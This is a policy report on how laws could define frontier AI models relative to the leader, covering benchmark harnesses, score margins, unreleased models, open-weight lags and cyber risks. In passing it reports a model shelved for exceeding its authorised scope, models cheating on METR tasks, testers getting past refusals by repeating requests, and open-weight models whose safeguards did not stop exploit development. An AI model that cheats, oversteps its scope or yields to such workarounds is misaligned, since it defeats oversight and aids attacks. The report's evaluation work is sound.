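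Newer models have not settled the question. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On November 17 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

### One model, several scores

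Even when everyone agrees on the test, a model's score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games and measures how well it works out what to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

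The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With OpenAI's settings, Sol solved all six levels. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses.

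Astra led with either harness, so a regulator who only needed to identify the leader could have ignored the difference between its two scores. The difference would matter for a rule based on how far other models trail the leader. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2%, which is 32.5 points behind Astra's lower score and almost 70 behind its higher one.

A standard harness treats all developers alike, which makes sense for a ranking. But it can understate what a model does in the software its customers actually use, and a regulator concerned about misuse should want to know the most a model can do. Testing each model with the best software available for it would address that concern, but the ranking would then partly measure the skill of whoever wrote the software.

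Less visible testing choices can change which of two models ranks higher. On DeepSWE, OpenAI scored Astra above Sol, 74.1% to 72.7%, while Artificial Analysis scored it below, 68% to 72%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's results and by 7.1 in Artificial Analysis's. Epoch AI has had trouble explaining such discrepancies because testers often do not report the prompt they used or how much randomness they allowed in answers. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of a different prompt.

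Which model leads can also depend on how much the tester spends per task. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index at their highest effort, but Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26. With a limit of $4 per task, Fable would have had to run at lower effort, and the two might not have tied.

Some differences in set-up are too small to explain a model's lead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that OpenAI's November claim used Fable 5.2's result on 113 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra's on all 122. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model replaced Fable. To close Astra's 5.5-point lead over the full set, Fable would have needed to average about 75 percentage points more on those nine tasks than on the others. That is very unlikely, so the missing tasks do not explain the lead. Fable also ran at its maximum effort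 and Astra at a setting called "xhigh".

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust. Cheating on a task does not show that the model could have done the work, though a regulator might still worry about a model that finds ways around the rules.

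### The best model may not be public

These results cover only models that someone has tested and reported on. At several points in 2026, a developer had an unreleased model that may have been stronger than any on sale, and outsiders knew more about some of these models than others.

Claude Mythos Preview is the easiest case because Epoch AI and METR both tested it before release, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on that organisation. Rivals could therefore learn something about how capable it was from independent measurements. Anthropic later released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, which it said it had made safe for general use.

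On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but did not release the model that produced them. Many of the manuscripts include formal proofs that a computer can check, so outsiders can verify those results. However, outsiders cannot find out how many attempts failed or how good the model is at biology or hacking, so they cannot place it on a general capability index.

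GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to assess. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so it seems never to have released version 6.1 to the public. A rival could know that GPT-6.1 Astra existed but had no scores for it to compare with those of its own models.

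Whether a regulator may count such models depends on the definition's wording. The White House commitments of July 2023 and the Frontier Model Forum's present definition exclude them, while the Seoul wording could include a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The EU AI Act uses the word "recorded", so a company's internal test results might be enough, though the Act does not specify who must do the recording.

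Counting unreleased models can have the awkward effect of removing a publicly available model from regulation. In the invented case, Cedar's score of 156 put the July line ten points lower, at 146, so Alder was covered at 150. Suppose another company has an unreleased model, Rowan, that scores 162. If Rowan counts, the line rises to 152. Alder then drops out of regulation, perhaps without its developer knowing why, even though the public can still use Alder but not Rowan.

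The law could avoid this by using only public models to set the line while still applying the duties to unreleased models above it. Rowan would be covered because it scores more than 146, and Alder would stay covered too. The line would be lower than the true frontier, so some developers would have more work, but fewer capable models would go unregulated.

The law would still need to define "public". Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. If the threshold depended only on models on sale at the time, it might have fallen during the suspension and risen again afterwards.

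Either approach needs a duty to report unreleased models. The law could require a developer to notify the authority when a new model beats the developer's best released model on a set of named tests. The report would have to include the scores, the harness and the amount of effort allowed. Naming the tests matters because companies' private measurements may not be comparable with public ones. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch's. The law would also have to specify when developers must report, such as at the end of training or at first use inside the company, because a training run produces many intermediate versions.

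The EU's existing notification duty covers only part of this, because it is based on an estimate of compute, and a company that never intends to offer the model in the EU has little reason to notify the Commission.

### Which models belong in the comparison?

The EU definition sets no territorial limit on "the most advanced models", but a national law could limit the comparison to models built in that country. In October, France's Mistral Large 4 became the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles*. If the EU compared only European models, Mistral's would define the frontier even though it trails the worldwide leaders.

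The choice between comparing models worldwide and comparing them only domestically matters most for countries behind the frontier. In September the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index. If a rule had covered models within ten points of the worldwide leaders, the threshold would have been 43 and the model would have fallen just below it. A rule that compared only Chinese models would easily have covered it. A domestic comparison therefore puts heavier duties on local developers, but a worldwide comparison depends on information about foreign models that a national regulator may have no power to obtain.

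A law also has to separate a model from the system around it. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 "with fallback" because a different model can answer when Fable refuses. OpenAI similarly used Opus 5 as the substitute in a health test. The score then partly reflects the substitute's performance. But if the tester removes the substitute and counts refusals as failures, a model with strong safeguards looks less capable than it is.

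Safeguards cause a larger problem when comparing dangerous skills. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards. The released version refuses to write such attacks, so an outside tester with access only to that version would badly underestimate the model's ability to write them. The Commission disregards safeguards when a provider tries to rebut the EU's presumption, so comparing models without safeguards would be consistent, but it would require the developers' cooperation.

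Specialised models make it unclear whether there should be one frontier or many. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Such a model could be the most capable model available for cyberattacks without leading a general index. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and Artificial Analysis has others for professions such as law, healthcare and finance. A regulator could use one index for each dangerous field, but it would first have to decide which fields are dangerous, which is the kind of judgement that a purely relative definition was supposed to avoid.

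### Error bands, votes and confidential tests

One reply is to treat a small lead as a tie. Epoch publishes a 90% credible interval for each model, the range that contains its true capability with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 each extended three points either way, and their errors were independent, there would be about a one in five chance that Fable was the better model despite its lower score of 165. A regulator could sensibly treat both as leaders.

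Overlapping intervals do not produce a clear group of leading models, however. If three models score 167, 163 and 159, each with a three-point error either way, the middle one overlaps with both of the others, but the top and bottom ones do not overlap, so the regulator still has to decide whether the third belongs in the group. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about which tests and harness to use. And a model that gets nearly everything right might have no score until it has results on harder tests, because Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%.

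A regulator could instead consult several indices and go by the majority. The three measures from September would not have produced a majority, since each model led on one and they tied on the third. With three models, the majority rankings can also be circular. If the indices rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A ranks above B on two of the three indices, B above C on two, and C above A on two. A better test is whether a model scores within a set distance of the top on at least two indices, because several models can pass and no circle can arise.

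The regulator must still choose the indices, and their votes are not independent. Humanity's Last Exam made up 10% of the Artificial Analysis index in September, so giving it a separate vote would have counted it twice. The organisations that run the indices can also change them without asking the regulator. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch's index and contributed researchers to it, and its parent company's models appear in the rankings, although Epoch controls the index.

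Any vote on which model leads would have to be quick. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, but that no later model has led for much more than three months. If a regulator allowed several months for objections, the model it finally named might already have lost the lead.

Governments could deal with hidden models and safeguards by confidentially testing every developer's best model, released or not, with the same harness and without safeguards. The American executive order of June 2026 already encourages developers to give the government early access. But a voluntary arrangement covers only the companies that agree to it, and even a compulsory one would not cover a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country.

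When test scores are confidential, other developers also cannot compare their models with the leading score or challenge a mistake in it. The government could publish the threshold without naming the model it is based on, but if the threshold suddenly rose by ten points, competitors and investors would know that someone had made a large advance. With only a few companies at the frontier, they could probably guess which one.

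## How close to the leader must a model be, and for how long?

A law that covered only the current leader would rarely cover a model for long. The top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Allowing a margin below the leader keeps a model covered after a rival overtakes it, and also covers models that never led. The margin's effect depends as much on the unit it is measured in as on its size.

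### Choosing a unit

The simplest margin is a number of points on an index. Epoch AI built its scale to be linear, so a five-point step should mean the same at 125 as at 160. When Epoch launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a model five points behind the leader can complete tasks about half as long as those the leader can complete, and a model ten points behind, about a quarter as long. Epoch warns that other things people care about need not rise at the same rate as the index, and these presumably include the harm a model could do.

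A margin set in months covers any model at least as good as the best one available that many months ago. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a one-year margin, and the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule is similar.

A law could also cover the top five models, or the best model from each of the top five developers. In Epoch AI's table from July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had all of the top five models. The second rule would have added Google, Meta and Alibaba, whose best models trailed the leader by six to eight points. A ranking by model also needs a rule for whether variants count separately, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro took two of the five places.

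Defining closeness as a share of the leader's score makes little sense on this index, because the scale has no true zero. GPT-5.5 Pro led the July table with 161.29, and five models scored at least 97% of that. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the distances between models would be the same, but only two models would reach 97% of the leader's 61.29. A share works better for quantities that start at zero, such as a time horizon.

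Training compute, the unit Kumar and Manning used, does start at zero, but a compute margin can exclude a better model while covering a worse one. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 only 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls both figures speculative. A margin of half an order of magnitude below Grok 4 would have covered the much larger GPT-4.5, which scores 137.6, but excluded GPT-5, which scores 150.0.

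The units also respond differently to the pace of progress:

| Margin | Progress speeds up | Progress stalls | One model jumps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, or a share of the score | models drop out sooner | models stay in and followers join them | many models can drop out at once |
| Months | the margin widens in points | the line climbs to the leader's own score | the line stays put until the jump is old enough |
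| Rank | places change hands faster | the same models keep their places | one model enters and one drops out |
| Compute | the line rises only if the largest runs grow | followers reach the line as they buy more compute | one huge run can exclude better models |

A margin set in months covers a smaller range of scores when the frontier stalls, as it did in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 was still leading in early 2024, so by that April a twelve-month margin put the threshold at GPT-4's own score of 125.8. GPT-4 Turbo, new that month, scored less than two points higher, so the margin covered a gap of less than two points.

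### Five points, applied to the record models

Suppose a law covers every model within five points of the leader. A model that takes the lead then stays covered until somebody releases one that scores more than five points higher. GPT-4 scored 125.82, so it would stay covered until the release of a model scoring above 130.82. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell just short in June 2024, with 130.00, and OpenAI's o1-preview exceeded the threshold that September. This calculation is the report's own, and the table repeats it for five models that led the index.

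| Model | Released | Score | Drops out above | First model above that score | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.82 | 130.82 | o1-preview (135.85), September 2024 | 18 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | 135.00 | o1-preview (135.85), September 2024 | under 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 155.00 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.55), February 2026 | 6 months |
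| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.29 | 166.29 | GPT-6 Astra (167), September 2026 | just over 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 174 | none by November 11, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored exactly 174 | at least 2 months |

Most of the scores come from the July 2026 edition of the index, but Astra's 167 comes from the September edition and the last row uses the November edition.

Models now stay covered for less time, mainly because progress has become faster. The record rose by about four points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Luck also affects how long a model stays covered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4, but both dropped out on the same day because o1-preview's jump raised the threshold above both their scores.

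These periods assume that the regulator compares models continuously. If it compared them only on January 1 and July 1, GPT-5 would have stayed covered until July 2026, almost 11 months after its release. GPT-5.5 Pro would stay covered until January 2027, twice as long as under continuous comparison. Infrequent comparisons therefore extend coverage as a wider margin would, but unevenly, since a model that falls behind in late June stays covered for only a few more days.

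The last row of the table is the least certain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 174 for Fable 5.2, released on November 9, and 169 for Astra, the previous record holder. Both scores are whole numbers, so the gap before rounding could be about four to six points. Even if it were exactly five, a rule that said "no more than five points behind" would cover Astra, but one that said "less than five" would not. No other model had scored higher than Astra, so, barring a tie, the law would have covered either one or two models worldwide.

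### When the index changes and the models do not

Because Epoch estimates all its scores together, new results for some models can shift the scores of others that nobody has retested. Such shifts could matter to a regulator if they move the leader's score. GPT-5.5 Pro led both this table and an earlier edition, published with Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, but its score rose by almost two points between them, and the five-point line rose with it.

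| | Earlier edition | July edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader | 159.35 | 161.29 |
| **Line, five points lower** | **154.35** | **156.29** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18, covered | 156.31, covered |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.13, covered | 156.22, not covered |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63, covered | 155.07, not covered |
| Muse Spark | 155.11, covered | 154.57, not covered |

In the earlier edition, ten models from four developers were within five points of the leader. In July, six of the ten, including all those from Google and Meta, were more than five points behind, though not because of a new leader.

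The July line also separates Opus 4.7 from GPT-5.4, though their scores differ by only 0.09 points. Epoch's uncertainty interval for each score is about ten points wide, twice the margin. Rounding every score to a whole number would have put GPT-5.4 back inside the line, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

A change of leader could have had the same effect. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro for first place, 161 to 160. The July table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, 161.29 to 161.00. If Fable 5 had been the reference model, the line would have been at 156.00 and would have covered GPT-5.4.

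GPT-5.5 Pro's own exit in September was almost as close. Astra's score of 167 set the threshold at 162, and GPT-5.5 Pro missed it by 0.71 points. The last revision had raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by much more than that, so another revision of the same size would have put it back above the threshold if Astra's score had stayed the same.

In November Epoch also changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. A one-point change is small on a chart of several years' progress, but it is a fifth of a five-point margin.

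The new method also involves choices, such as how to clip perfect scores (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The index's formula approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score has to be clipped to a slightly lower value. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, which determine where the line falls.

The Artificial Analysis index has the same problem, since a later edition raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 53 to 57. That edition also scores Astra at 43 on its lowest effort setting, so one model's scores can differ by 14 points within the same edition. A margin in points therefore means little unless the law also specifies the index, edition and effort setting.

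One remedy is to use separate lines for entry and exit. A model could enter coverage when it comes within five points of the leader and leave only when it falls more than seven behind. In the July edition, the exit line would have been 154.29, and all six models that dropped out would have stayed in, though Muse Spark by less than 0.3 points. The drawback is that two models with the same score can have different duties if one was already covered and the other was not.

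A law could also use the new method to state the margin as a probability. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. With Astra as the leader, a law covering any model with at least a one in ten chance of being more capable than it would have included Opus 5.5 and excluded Fable 5.1. Unlike a margin set as a fixed number of points, this accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. But further testing usually reduces that uncertainty, so a model could drop out of the law's coverage merely because researchers had tested it more.

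### Four months is not always five points

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by about 15 points a year, so a five-point margin equals about four months of progress. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so they would probably fall near the edge of that margin.

But Epoch also measured that gap in points, and the average was eight. The two figures are compatible because progress comes in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.41 in the July table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach that level, five months earlier. The leader on April 20 was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 9.9 points, although Kimi K2.6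 was only three days further behind in time.

In the July table, a five-point margin would have covered no open-weight models. The strongest, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 8.6 points behind the leader. A ten-point margin would have included it and, narrowly, Kimi K2.6. The true gap may be wider, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. Legislators who want to cover open-weight models should therefore measure the gap in points, instead of converting it from months, before choosing a margin.

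### A twelve-month margin

On July 1, 2026, a twelve-month margin would have covered every model at least as good as the leader of July 1, 2025. That was OpenAI's o3, with 147.10 in the July table, so the margin was worth about 14 points. Many more developers come in than under the five-point rule:

| Developer | Best model in the July table | Score | Within five points | Within twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
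| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | yes | yes |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.07 | no | yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.57 | no | yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.19 | no | yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.72 | no | yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.41 | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.73 | no | yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.94 | no | yes |

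The number of covered models rises from six to at least 34, and the number of developers from two to nine. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, would still have been far outside the class, at 135.29. The wider class includes cheaper models from the leading developers, such as GPT-5.4 Mini. Four of the five Chinese and American newcomers below Meta in the table are Chinese companies, over which a Western regulator may have little power.

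A record model also stays covered for longer, because it drops out only a year after another model overtakes it, however large the new model's lead. GPT-4 would have been covered for about 23 months and GPT-5 for about 14. Leads now last a median of seven weeks, so a typical record model would be covered for a little under 14 months.

A class defined in points can empty overnight when a new model jumps ahead, while one defined in months empties slowly when progress stalls. A law could cover any model that passes either test, so that the lower of the two lines applies. On the day of Astra's release, the five-point line was 162 and the twelve-month line was 150, GPT-5's score, so the lower line would have kept GPT-5.5 Pro covered. In April 2024, the five-point line would have been the lower one. The combined class is always at least as large as either class alone, so a regulator would need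 enough staff to supervise dozens of models when progress is fast.

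## What happens to models that the frontier leaves behind?

As long as progress continues, every covered model eventually drops out, whatever margin a law uses. Under the five-point rule, GPT-5.5 would have lost its status in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April AISI saw in GPT-5.5 one of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The model could do the same things in October as in April. If those abilities justified legal duties in the spring, it is hard to see how the release of a better model could remove the justification.

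This is the central objection to relative definitions, and it may understate the problem. A model's weights stay the same after release, but people get better at using them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's recent success in finding security flaws to more capable models and much better techniques for steering and combining them. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model could therefore fall outside the definition and become more dangerous afterwards.

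### Old models, followers and open weights

How much the public loses when a model drops out of regulation depends on who still controls it. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on servers it controls. AISI explains that a developer in that position can detect and stop misuse, improve safeguards when someone gets around them, restrict access, or withdraw the model. Once the model drops out, the developer no longer has any legal duty to take these steps, even though they would still work. It may continue anyway, because its newest model is still covered and the same staff can monitor both.

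A relative definition may never cover a new model from a developer behind the frontier if the model only reaches last year's level. That developer may also sell the same ability much more cheaply. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, on cyber tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

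DeepSeek V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. Users can strip out its safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. They may not need to remove the safeguards, though. When the model refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply repeated the request a few times. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers also examined another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not block the development of exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or other offensive cyber operations.

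Few legal duties can have much effect once a developer has published a model's weights, so it matters little whether the model later stops being regulated. It matters much more whether the law covers the model on the day of release. A five-point margin would have covered none of the open-weight models in Epoch's July table, so regulators would have missed their main opportunity to require testing or a delay.

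### The ratchet effect

Under relative rules, each gain by the leader can permanently raise the baseline for judging everyone else. The consequences for models and developers behind the frontier depend on which part of the law refers to the frontier.

If a covered model is defined relative to the frontier, each new leading model raises the threshold, and models that fall below it are no longer covered. By contrast, duties that refer to the state of the art require developers to keep up with the leaders' practice. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers in its upper tier to evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art. Under the testing proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, developers would test models as agents using a standard set of software tools, which the regulator would update so that it did not lag too far behind the state of the art. If the leaders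 adopted more elaborate tools, every developer still covered would eventually need them too, including those with far less revenue to pay for the work.

Together, these two effects mean that a small difference in score can make a large difference in duties. In the invented case, with the line at 146, a developer whose model scores 147 has to match the practice of Cedar's developer, while one whose model scores 145 has no extra duties. The difference in duties grows whenever the leaders improve their safety work, and it gives developers some reason to stay just below the line.

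The line could also fall if the leading model were withdrawn. Suppose Cedar's developer withdraws it in August because of a serious fault, so that Alder, at 150, is again the best available model. If only available models count, the line returns to 140 and Birch, at 142, is covered again. If Cedar still counts, the line stays at 146 and Birch remains uncovered.

The EU definition refers to the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. Cedar's test results would remain on record after its withdrawal, which supports keeping the line where it is. But a withdrawn model is arguably no longer among "the most advanced". Heim and Koessler read the definition as covering the models at and above the frontier at any given time, because drafters who wanted a fixed date would have named one. Under their reading, the line could fall.

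Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that an authority could in theory lower its threshold and bring models back under regulation, but they call this "counter-intuitive" because capabilities are continually improving. That is sensible as a general trend, but it doesn't account for withdrawals. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its leading models, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. A permanent withdrawal would be a better reason to bring developers back under the law than a suspension of a few weeks, which would be a poor one. A law could therefore wait until the leading model had been unavailable for, say, six months before lowering the threshold.

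### The case for letting models go

Defenders of a moving line can reply that last year's dangers are no longer new, and that society has had time to prepare for them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply the economic model behind this reply. They write a model's performance, p, as a function of the money invested in training compute, i:

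p = f(i)

The function f improves over time because chips become cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. The cost of reaching a given performance therefore falls, which is called the access effect. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys better performance, which is called the performance effect.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears once performance passes a certain level. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first. As f improves, a medium-sized company reaches it, and later an individual does, but by then the largest developer has moved well beyond it. In this model, each new dangerous ability appears first among the leading developers and then spreads to others.

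Pilz and colleagues call the time before a dangerous ability reaches malicious actors a critical period. Governments can use it to build defences if leading developers test their models and share what they find. Those developers can also use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

Helen Toner and Fist preferred a cutting-edge definition in 2023. Toner later named the interval an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know how quickly AI is advancing can concentrate on the few largest systems, but to stop anybody from using AI to hack a power grid, it has to control a fixed capability, which becomes cheaper every year. She thinks something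 that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

Preventing such a capability from ever spreading would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls, which she expects to fail. She would rather use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help infrastructure companies improve their security.

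Competition is another argument for exempting models behind the frontier. Toner and Fist note that rules aimed only at the most expensive models exempt smaller developers. Heim and Koessler warn that as training becomes cheaper, a fixed compute threshold imposes costs on startups and academics, but that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare them accepts more risk for society. Developers behind the frontier can also be large, however. In Epoch's July table, Google and Meta were among the developers whose best models fell outside a five-point margin, and neither has much need for an exemption.

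The adaptation argument is a good reason to place duties on the leading developers but a weaker reason to exempt everyone else, because the buffer only helps if somebody uses it to build defences. Under a relative definition, a model stops being regulated when a better one comes out, whether or not hospitals have fixed their networks by then.

Some dangers may also be very hard to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Leading developers may not be the first to encounter every danger, either. AlphaFold needed only about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Toner limits her own argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that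 escape human control.

### How long the buffer lasts

Open-weight models give a rough measure of the time available, since almost anyone with suitable hardware can use them once they are released. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by three months on its general index, compared with four in its 2026 estimate. In mid-2026, AISI compared the cyber skills of two leading open-weight models with those of earlier closed ones. It used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further estimates from that autumn.

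| Test | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, October 2025 | average of leading models | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch's general index, since January 2026 | average of leading models | 4 months (8 points) |
| AISI's separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's main simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
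| AISI's main simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
| Epoch's questions on furniture assembly, September 2026 | leading models | about 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, and its cyber estimate from October is at the upper end of AISI's range, although the two organisations use different tests. AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence than the separate tasks because there are fewer of them. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

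Given these lags, a narrow margin could leave followers uncovered. With a five-point margin on Epoch's general index, an open-weight model four months behind would be at the edge of coverage. One seven months behind would be almost nine points below the leader and would never be covered. With a twelve-month margin, a follower released four to seven months after the leader would be covered on release and for at least five to eight months afterwards.

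A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. GLM-5.2 reached the level of February's Opus 4.6 after four months, but that lag doesn't establish how long open-weight developers will need to match the jumps that AISI saw in April in GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI warns against using it as a prediction.

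The lag also differs from the buffer. Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens. The buffer ends when bad actors get the capability, which could happen early if someone steals a closed model's weights.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of weights. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That delay adds little to a lag of six or seven months.

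### How fast defences improve

In one well-documented case, defenders used this time to fix vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 of them in February 2026, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 as high severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tasks but came out four months after it, so most users had plenty of time to update first.

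Access to Mythos Preview made Mozilla faster still. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

But a fix protects only the people who install it. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after sending out a fix, because some users are slow to update. Even users who update promptly can be exposed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The attacks needed only one click from the victim, and GLM-5.3 built them for six releases at roughly $1,000 per release.

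Software security provides a nearly direct test of the adaptation argument, and the result is mixed. Frontier models helped Mozilla remove hundreds of flaws. But a published fix can also show an attacker where to look, so faster repairs give weaker models more fixes to work from. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch's cyber index, so a law that covered only models within four months of the frontier on that index would have exempted it.

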